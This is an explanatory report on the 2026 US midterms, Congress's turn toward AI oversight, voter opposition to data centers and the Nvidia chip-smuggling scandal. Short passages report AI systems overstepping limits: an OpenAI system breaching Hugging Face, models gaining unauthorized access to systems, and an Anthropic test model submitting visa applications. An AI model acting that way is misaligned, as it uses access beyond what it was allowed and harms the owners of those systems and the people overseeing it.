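# The 2026 US midterm elections and Congress's turn toward AI oversight

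## AI policy before November and the powers of the outgoing Congress

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Republicans had controlled both since January 2025. The vote came during a period of bad news for American AI companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, faced questions about chips that ended up in China and about its chief executive's ties to a suspected spy. Outages hit airlines, banks and government networks, and protesters gathered at the stock market debut of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By early December, committees in both chambers had questioned Nvidia's former chief executive, and members had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models.

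The main events, in order:

- 29 October: The New York Times publishes its first report on links between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, and a suspected Chinese spy.
- 3 November: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- 5 November: Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lose $2.5 trillion in market value. Basu and Berkowitz (2026), in *The AI industry's week from hell*, call it the exchange's worst session since April 2025.
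- 6 November: Reuters reports that Democrats plan a flood of AI bills for the new Congress.
- 8 November: News breaks that Huang has admitted to an affair with the suspected spy and that Nvidia's board will investigate.
- 10 November: Anthropic sets out plans to raise up to $64.4 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, roughly $600 billion less than investors had envisioned some months before.
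- By 14 November: Huang has left his post, as Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, reports.
- During November: Outages disrupt airlines, banks and government networks.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares begin trading, and protesters gather at the debut.
- Week of 30 November: House and Senate committees question Huang, and members of Congress publish two new bills on advanced AI.
- 3 December: Huang testifies in the Senate. On the same day a White House task force and six AI companies agree on dates for a set of voluntary safety measures.

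### Who holds power until 3 January

Republicans still control both chambers during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the winners. Under the Constitution, the old members keep their seats until noon on 3 January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills come to a vote. It also controls subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. A committee can go to court if a company refuses a subpoena, but a company may decline a minority member's written request for records.

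Democrats gain those powers in January, but Republican chairs have already been using them. Huang's hearings took place under Republican majorities, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts that subpoenas for Nvidia's board are likely, with many more hearings and subpoenas to follow once Democrats take over.

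A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses. Its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress, where committees start over. Almost every AI bill that members introduced this autumn will probably lapse when the current Congress ends in January. One of the three bills on frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is still a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing it, so its sponsors lose little from the January deadline. President Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto whatever the new majority passes.

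Oversight is inquiry through hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and a single committee can carry it out. Regulation means binding rules, which require Congress to pass a law or rely on one it has already passed. As of 6 December, Congress had questioned AI companies at length, but none of the three bills on frontier models had become law.

### Export controls, the defense bill and preemption

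Export controls are US rules that require a government license to sell certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Officials worry in particular about chip diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden place or user after a sale that looked lawful, whether or not the seller knew.

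The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, is probably the best chance to put an AI or chip provision into law before 3 January. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, usually in December, so members try to attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a federal standard as a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place, or as a ceiling, which overrides them. None of the three frontier bills would override stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

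### The June order and the unpublished framework

Before November, the federal government dealt with frontier models mainly through voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to share early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to lead testing of the models.

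Some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, took a softer approach, under which developers may choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before a wider release. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other agencies 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). It expressly does not authorize mandatory preclearance or licensing, in which a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

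Even a voluntary scheme was a change for an administration that had criticized AI regulation. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* described it as a fundamental departure from the earlier hands-off approach. That same month, the government also went beyond voluntary measures. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, which Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes to the US government rather than to technical or business reasons.

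The agencies finished their framework in August, but the White House did not release the text. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explained on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

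Outsiders have therefore had to guess how voluntary the framework is. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and listed what the public did not know, including which models it covers and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. Hashim and colleagues similarly think that a Senate bill that would require approval before release in effect formalizes the administration's current approach.

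This can be reconciled with an order that rules out licensing, because a company that wants federal contracts and has watched two leading models become unavailable for 18 days may not feel free to decline a "voluntary" review. If Conner and Hashim are right, existing practice is closer to the new bills than the text of the June order suggests. The bills would then add published standards and a legal basis to a process companies already go through.

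### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the main AI companies. The other signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main commitments. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place and bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A board committee would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this or had promised to.

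Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Earlier that day, he had promised never to stifle AI's growth. The signers left room for later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Reactions were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei, who had just signed,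 said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, to deal with the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported its creation on 4 October. The name comes from an order Trump signed on the day of the accord to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, but the force deals with the models that companies are building and selling now. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, and Scott Kupor.

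The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027, almost six weeks into the new Congress. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the early tasks. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. The first case before the force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the force's leaders warned all the companies against "delayed notification". According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

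The force has a weak legal basis. The president created it, Congress has passed no law giving it powers, and the accord it oversees is nonbinding. Its members can still put pressure on companies through their other jobs. Michael's department buys AI systems, and the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which might extend to a company that breaks a safety pledge it made publicly. The agencies had finished the framework for reviewing model releases two months before the force was created. The force's announced work runs alongside that review and covers what companies do internally and how quickly they report problems.

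The accord had no dates in it until 3 December, when the force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to:

| Step | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
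| Bring minimum in-house standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only a goal. The first deadline falls three days before Democrats take over Congress, so the companies can point to some progress when the new committee chairs ask about it.

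### Concern in Congress before the election

Members of Congress criticized federal AI policy well before the vote. In June, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized Trump's order for how much it still allowed companies to do, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August other lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

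Between those two dates the safety problem became much more concrete. In July the public learned that an OpenAI system had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pandey counts this as the first in a series of disclosures through the summer and autumn by developers whose models had gained unauthorized access to systems. By late September, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure doesn't show how serious the typical incident was, but it made it hard to treat the July breach as an isolated event.

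In September, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

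Congress was already working on AI legislation before the election. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, published four days later, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. That count includes bills to help the industry grow as well as bills to regulate it, and introducing a bill takes a member little effort. The Senate effort is better evidence of a turn toward oversight, because it had support from both parties about eight weeks before the election.

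### Two accounts of the turn

News coverage after the election linked Congress's turn toward AI oversight and tighter export controls to the events of November. The strongest version of this claim is that the midterms, the Nvidia scandal and the outages caused the turn. The timing fits. Democrats will gain subpoena power only because of the election, committees would hardly have questioned Huang about a suspected spy without the scandal, and two of the three frontier bills appeared within about a month of the vote.

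The rival account is that these events hastened a turn already under way. Pandey's article is one of the clearest statements of the November story, but it also gives the rival account some support. One of the four crises in its title is the safety crisis that began in July, and Pandey writes that "cracks were already showing" when Trump announced the accord. Beyer's record also lends the rival account some support. He criticized the June order and is one of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the frontier bills.

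If the events of November caused the turn, the new bills should mostly address what went wrong that month, and many of their backers should be members who had shown little interest in AI rules before. If those events only sped it up, the bills should address complaints from the summer and have familiar sponsors, and the election and the scandal should mainly affect the timing and the number of votes. This may vary by bill. For example, Nvidia's troubles could be a major reason for a measure against chip smuggling but have almost nothing to do with one on testing AI models.

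## Whether the midterm result was a vote about AI

Commentators who called the result an AI "backlash" combined three separate claims. The first is that voters dislike AI or the data centers where companies train and run it. The second is that the issue changed whom some people voted for, or whether they voted at all. The third is that voters gave the winners a mandate to pass particular laws, which is the hardest to show because a ballot for Congress records only which candidate a person chose. The evidence from November is strong for dislike of data centers, mixed on how many votes the issue affected, and weak for any mandate to regulate frontier models.

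### Seats that changed hands

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 seats in the House and Republicans had won 173. No party has had a bigger majority since Democrats won 267 seats in 1990 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The newest result came from southern Minnesota, where a recount left the Democrat 317 votes ahead out of more than 325,000 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December because no candidate won a majority in November (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

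Democrats needed 51 seats to control the Senate. According to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), they had 54 to the Republicans' 44 on the morning after the vote, with two seats undecided. One of those was in Mississippi, where dozens of votes separated the candidates.

Democrats gained seven of the 54 Senate seats from Republicans. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Kansas had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa from Republicans.

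### Data centers in the Ohio and Texas campaigns

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Brown tied them to electricity prices and public subsidies. Husted replied that the companies would bear the cost of expansion under a bill that Zhou (2026), in *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?*, calls the Electricity User Protection Act. Ohio already has a similar rule, which requires a large new data center to pay for at least 85% of its contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. Brown won 50% to 45%, with nearly all the votes counted.

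In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Accounts of what Hinojosa promised on data centers differ. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, described the promise as an immediate moratorium on new data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). *Midterm Backlash Against AI Infrastructure* (Scott, 2026) describes it as a moratorium or new requirements on construction, and as only part of the platform. Either policy would matter a great deal to the industry, because forecasters expect Texas to have about a quarter of US data center capacity by 2030.

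The winning Democrats in the Ohio and Georgia governor's races had also taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

### The local ballot measures

Voters in some places voted directly on data centers. On 3 November, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

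| Result | What the measure would do | Number | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Set zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved | Require voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
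| Approved | Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved | Express opposition, without binding force | 2 | Illinois |
| Defeated | Express support, without binding force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated | Rezone land so that data centers could go there | 4 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Add data centers to the approved uses of a site | 1 | Nevada |
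| Defeated | Uphold terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |

Other published counts are a little lower. On 4 November, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 39 of the 41 as wins for opponents of data centers. A day later, Newton reported bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions. Mahoney (2026) counted by town in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

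Some places voted on several measures, which explains part of the confusion. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four rezoning questions, and Adams County, Ohio, voted on two zoning measures. The 40 wins on Ballotpedia's list therefore come from at most 36 places, so Newton's 38 is probably a count of measures made before the last results came in.

Newton's wording also overstates how many restrictions voters passed. They approved 27, and in the other 13 cases they rejected a proposal that favored data centers, which left local rules unchanged. Sources also classify bans differently. Trapnell names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Ballotpedia counts three full bans in the state, probably because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

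Limits won more than 70% of the vote in 30 contests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Time. But nine of the 40 wins had no legal force, and the places that voted were not representative of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote when someone has already proposed a data center there.

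National polls partly make up for this. Large majorities of voters, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data center in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An earlier Gallup poll put local opposition at 71%, according to Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). Opposition was therefore widespread, including in places with no measure on the ballot.

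### What the polls measured

NBC's exit poll is the main evidence that AI influenced people's votes. Scott reports that 56% of voters called AI development and data centers "a crucial or major factor" in their decision. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, and Reason give the same figure but mention only data centers. The difference matters for whether the result was a mandate, because a voter who objects to a data center being built nearby could call data centers a major factor without having any view on how companies develop AI.

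NBC's figure most likely comes from the same national voter poll as the results ABC News published, which had about 79,500 respondents. The polling firm SSRS ran the 2025 version jointly for the national news organizations, combining mailed invitations, phone and text interviews, online panels and interviews at polling places. With that many respondents, chance error is tiny, and the wording of the questions matters far more.

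An October Pew Research Center survey gives a different impression. According to Zhou, who reports the survey second-hand, 84% of registered voters considered the economy crucial to their vote and 44% considered AI important. The shares total more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one issue.

Several differences between the polls probably explain why Pew's 44% is lower than NBC's 56%. Pew surveyed registered voters some weeks before the election, and some of them will not have voted. NBC surveyed people who had voted, after a campaign full of ads about data centers. NBC's question also named data centers, which people can see and hear, while Pew's result is for AI as an issue. The answer scales probably differed too, and "major factor" may be an easier standard to meet than Pew's. The 12-point gap is therefore poor evidence that AI gained importance in the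 last weeks of the campaign.

The number falls much further when people have to choose a single issue. In an October NBC poll cited by Reason, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. These results are compatible with the 56%, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue.

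### Whether data centers cost Republicans their majorities

Voters had many reasons besides AI to turn against Republicans. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a poll of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator, a progressive polling project. Inflation and the cost of living motivated voters most, and health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also played a part. AI is not among its main findings. About three-quarters of voters described the economy as "not good" or "poor", according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026).

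Trump himself was unpopular. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 60% disapproved of his performance and 58% thought he was doing a worse job than in his first term. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by him.

Republicans lost ground almost everywhere. By 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, according to Bonatesta, and had added seats in 54 chambers across 33 states. Republicans had not added seats in any chamber. If data centers had driven the result, Republican losses should have been concentrated where the issue was prominent.

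The Senate results show the same pattern. News reports on the data center vote focused on Ohio, Texas, Georgia and Iowa, but Democrats also won in Kansas for the first time in 94 years. North Carolina and South Carolina are better comparisons, because three places in Kansas approved partial data center bans the same day. Neither Carolina had a local measure on data centers, and Democrats gained a Senate seat in both.

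Even if data centers decided the Senate races in Ohio, Texas and Iowa, the three states that Scott says investors should watch most closely, Democrats would still have had 51 seats without them, just enough for control. In the House, they could have lost 42 of their 260 seats and kept the majority. Data centers may still have decided individual races, such as the one in southern Minnesota, where the Republican would have won if 159 voters had switched sides.

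Campaign advertising provides another test of whether the data center issue won votes. Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. Reason's Christian Britschgi suggests that Democrats found it hard to stand out because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to choose the issue, which would make the advertisements look less effective than they were. But before the vote, operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

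There is some evidence on the other side. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in that finding. An advantage on an issue also doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, especially in a year when voters preferred Democrats on almost everything, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026).

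CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but party loyalty outweighed that opposition, and they still mainly voted for Republican candidates.

The data center issue probably added to a victory that prices and Trump's unpopularity would have produced anyway. Britschgi, whose headline makes the opposite case, still writes that it would be "silly" to credit such large margins to a single issue.

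### From local data centers to frontier models

Even a vote clearly about data centers would not show what people want from Congress on frontier models. None of the 41 measures covered testing models, licensing them or making developers liable for harm. The usual complaints about data centers, according to Trapnell, are water and electricity use, land use, noise from cooling systems and pressure on local grids. A warehouse of ordinary web servers could cause all of these. Someone might want the building stopped but be happy for the company to train the same model in another state.

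Britschgi links data centers to national politics through the cost of living, arguing that voters mainly fear higher electricity prices and that anger about data centers therefore adds to a more general anger about prices. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports April polling in which the biggest question for many Americans was what a data center might do to life in their community. That concern is even further than electricity prices from the rules Congress is considering for AI models.

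The result can arguably be read more broadly, too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", including debates about inequality and the closeness of billionaires to political leaders. A data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so people who are uneasy about AI in general may express that by voting against one.

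Americans are uneasy about AI in general. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by Time, about 52% said the spread of AI into everyday life worried them more than it excited them, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than worried, and about 60% wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives. These answers suggest that many voters would be open to rules on frontier models, but the pollsters did not ask them to choose between particular rules or weigh the drawbacks.

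The people who campaign on these issues are also divided. Newton counts more than 800 local groups fighting data centers and writes that they rarely speak to parents of children harmed by chatbots or to political committees concerned with AI safety. Newton doubts that restrictions on data centers would do much about the models, and expects them mostly to "buy time", since developers can build in other states or countries.

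### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their executives tried to influence the election through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Newton, pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars over the election cycle and got almost nothing for it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, similarly found that the super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories.

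That total is not directly comparable to spending on data center advertising. CNBC, which Scott cites, counted $173 million of general election advertising tied to data centers. About $140 million came from advertisers aligned with Democrats, and nearly all of those advertisements were negative. Critics therefore paid for most of the advertising on this issue, regardless of how much the industry and Musk spent overall.

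The losses of candidates backed by this money are weak evidence that voters were revolting against AI. Republicans lost heavily, so a group that backed Republican candidates would have done badly whatever its policies. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump. Incoming Democratic committee chairs are likely to remember gifts like this, although Franzen points out that the donation came from Brockman personally and not from OpenAI.

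The industry had more success through direct access to the White House, which didn't depend on an election result. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions behind the September accord and circulated language that ended up in it. But the accord is voluntary, and a Democratic Congress can try to replace it with law.

### The fall in technology stocks

Share prices suggest what investors expected the new Congress and governors to do. On the morning after the election, shares fell most at smaller companies that build AI data centers or rent out computing power. CoreWeave fell 12.3% in early trading, IREN 14.9% and Applied Digital 8.5%, according to Scott. The largest cloud companies were broadly unaffected. This pattern fits the idea that investors feared local and state restrictions, because a ban would hurt a small company with a few large projects more than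 one that can build elsewhere. Tesla fell 5.1%, which many on Wall Street attributed to Musk's politics and the Democratic gains in Texas.

The much larger fall came a day later, on 5 November, when Nasdaq companies lost $2.5 trillion in value. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) links the sell-off to the election and the prospect of Democratic control of Congress. It mentions historic losses at the biggest technology companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Meta and Alphabet.

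Time attributed a stock market shock to the reports about Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese spy, which could explain at least some of the market's losses rather than the election. The first report appeared on 29 October, before the election, but Huang's admission became public only on 8 November, after the $2.5 trillion loss. Investors had both the election and the scandal on their minds that week, and the size of the fall isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. The losses on 4 November are easier to interpret because they hit the companies most exposed to limits on data centers.

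In either case, the market reacted to what politicians might do. Investors can expect stricter rules from a Democratic Congress even if hardly anyone voted for Democrats because of AI.

### The argument over a mandate

Newton makes the fullest case that Democrats won a mandate to rein in both data centers and frontier AI companies. Newton accepts that voters punished Republicans over prices, Iran and corruption, but sees discontent with the administration's "full-throated endorsement of Big Tech oligarchy" as another powerful factor, so the case does not depend on AI being the main issue. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the vote an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, goes further and treats dislike of data centers as the clearest message of the election.

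Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that AI was "rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail". Franzen finds no single Democratic mandate on AI and notes that the party's new senators come from very different states. Their voters may agree that Trump went too far in backing the industry but disagree about what to do.

How much voter support lawmakers can claim from the midterms depends on the law. The towns that passed binding limits have given their officials a clear instruction. Hinojosa can reasonably claim support for restricting data centers in Texas after campaigning on it and winning. The case is weaker for a national moratorium, which some members of Congress have proposed, because it would also cover states where the subject hardly came up. It is weakest for rules on testing and releasing frontier models, because the promises that made news in Ohio and Texas were about data centers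 and electricity bills.

Congress can regulate AI without a mandate from voters. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the midterms may be a turning point for the industry, even though AI was seldom central to the campaign, because the result changes who will write the laws. Politicians also act on what they believe voters meant. On 11 November, eight days after the vote, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to Politico. His party had just lost both chambers, and in polls, most Republican voters had said they didn't want a data center nearby.

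## The Nvidia chip-smuggling scandal

The scandal centers on a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm and Nvidia customer.

News coverage tends to merge four claims: that Nvidia's controlled chips reached China, that Megaspeed smuggled them, that Nvidia knew, and that Chinese intelligence targeted Jensen Huang. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Smugglers have pleaded guilty to sending Nvidia chips to China, and Jensen Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, but prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December. What Nvidia knew is disputed, and the claim that Alice Huang was a spy relies on intelligence the government has not published.

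### From the first inquiry to Huang's return

Megaspeed is a cloud company that runs servers in data centers and rents out their computing power. The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official history of the case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

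Megaspeed denies breaking any law and says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 (黃, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, 2026). Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning (AP, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026).

The New York Times report of 29 October 2026 drew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, into the case. On 4 November the Republican chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked him to attend a closed briefing, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Four days later, news broke that Huang had admitted the affair, and he resigned on 12 November.

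Trump acknowledged that he wanted Huang back partly because of the falling stock market, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vice President JD Vance offered to make administration officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after 11 days. Trump has said he would be willing to pardon Huang if necessary, though he did not expect it to be, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

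The government blacklisted Megaspeed in the week of the reinstatement, over concerns that it helped move Nvidia chips to China illegally. The Justice Department and Nvidia's board were still investigating when Huang went to Congress.

### What Huang admitted

House members questioned Huang under oath and behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) puts the interview at nearly 12 hours and the transcript at 253 pages. Huang also said "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), so he gave one of these two answers about every two and a half minutes.

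The subjects Huang said he did not know about or recall are more revealing than the number of such answers, which proves little by itself because lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess. They included how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue those chips brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the firm and why it had stopped selling to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, lists these subjects and points out that he had 27 days to prepare. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) also described him as largely evasive.

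Huang changed his position on smuggling. In 2025 he said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December he told the House that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, called this an admission under oath that some chips had reached China through diversion, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

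Huang gave his clearest answer on 3 December, at the public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. He told Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia supplies computer makers, which build its chips into servers for data centers and cloud companies. Huang said the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

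Huang said that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips and maintained that it had complied with export controls. Some reports went further than he did, including *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026), which said he had admitted that his company smuggled chips into China.

His admission was politically important but added little to what was already known about smuggling. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The government seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Prosecutors also accuse another defendant of helping to invent a story to get detained chips released, according to the Department of Justice's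 *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The administration counts 17 defendants charged across six semiconductor investigations, and most of the accusations, including this one, are unproven.

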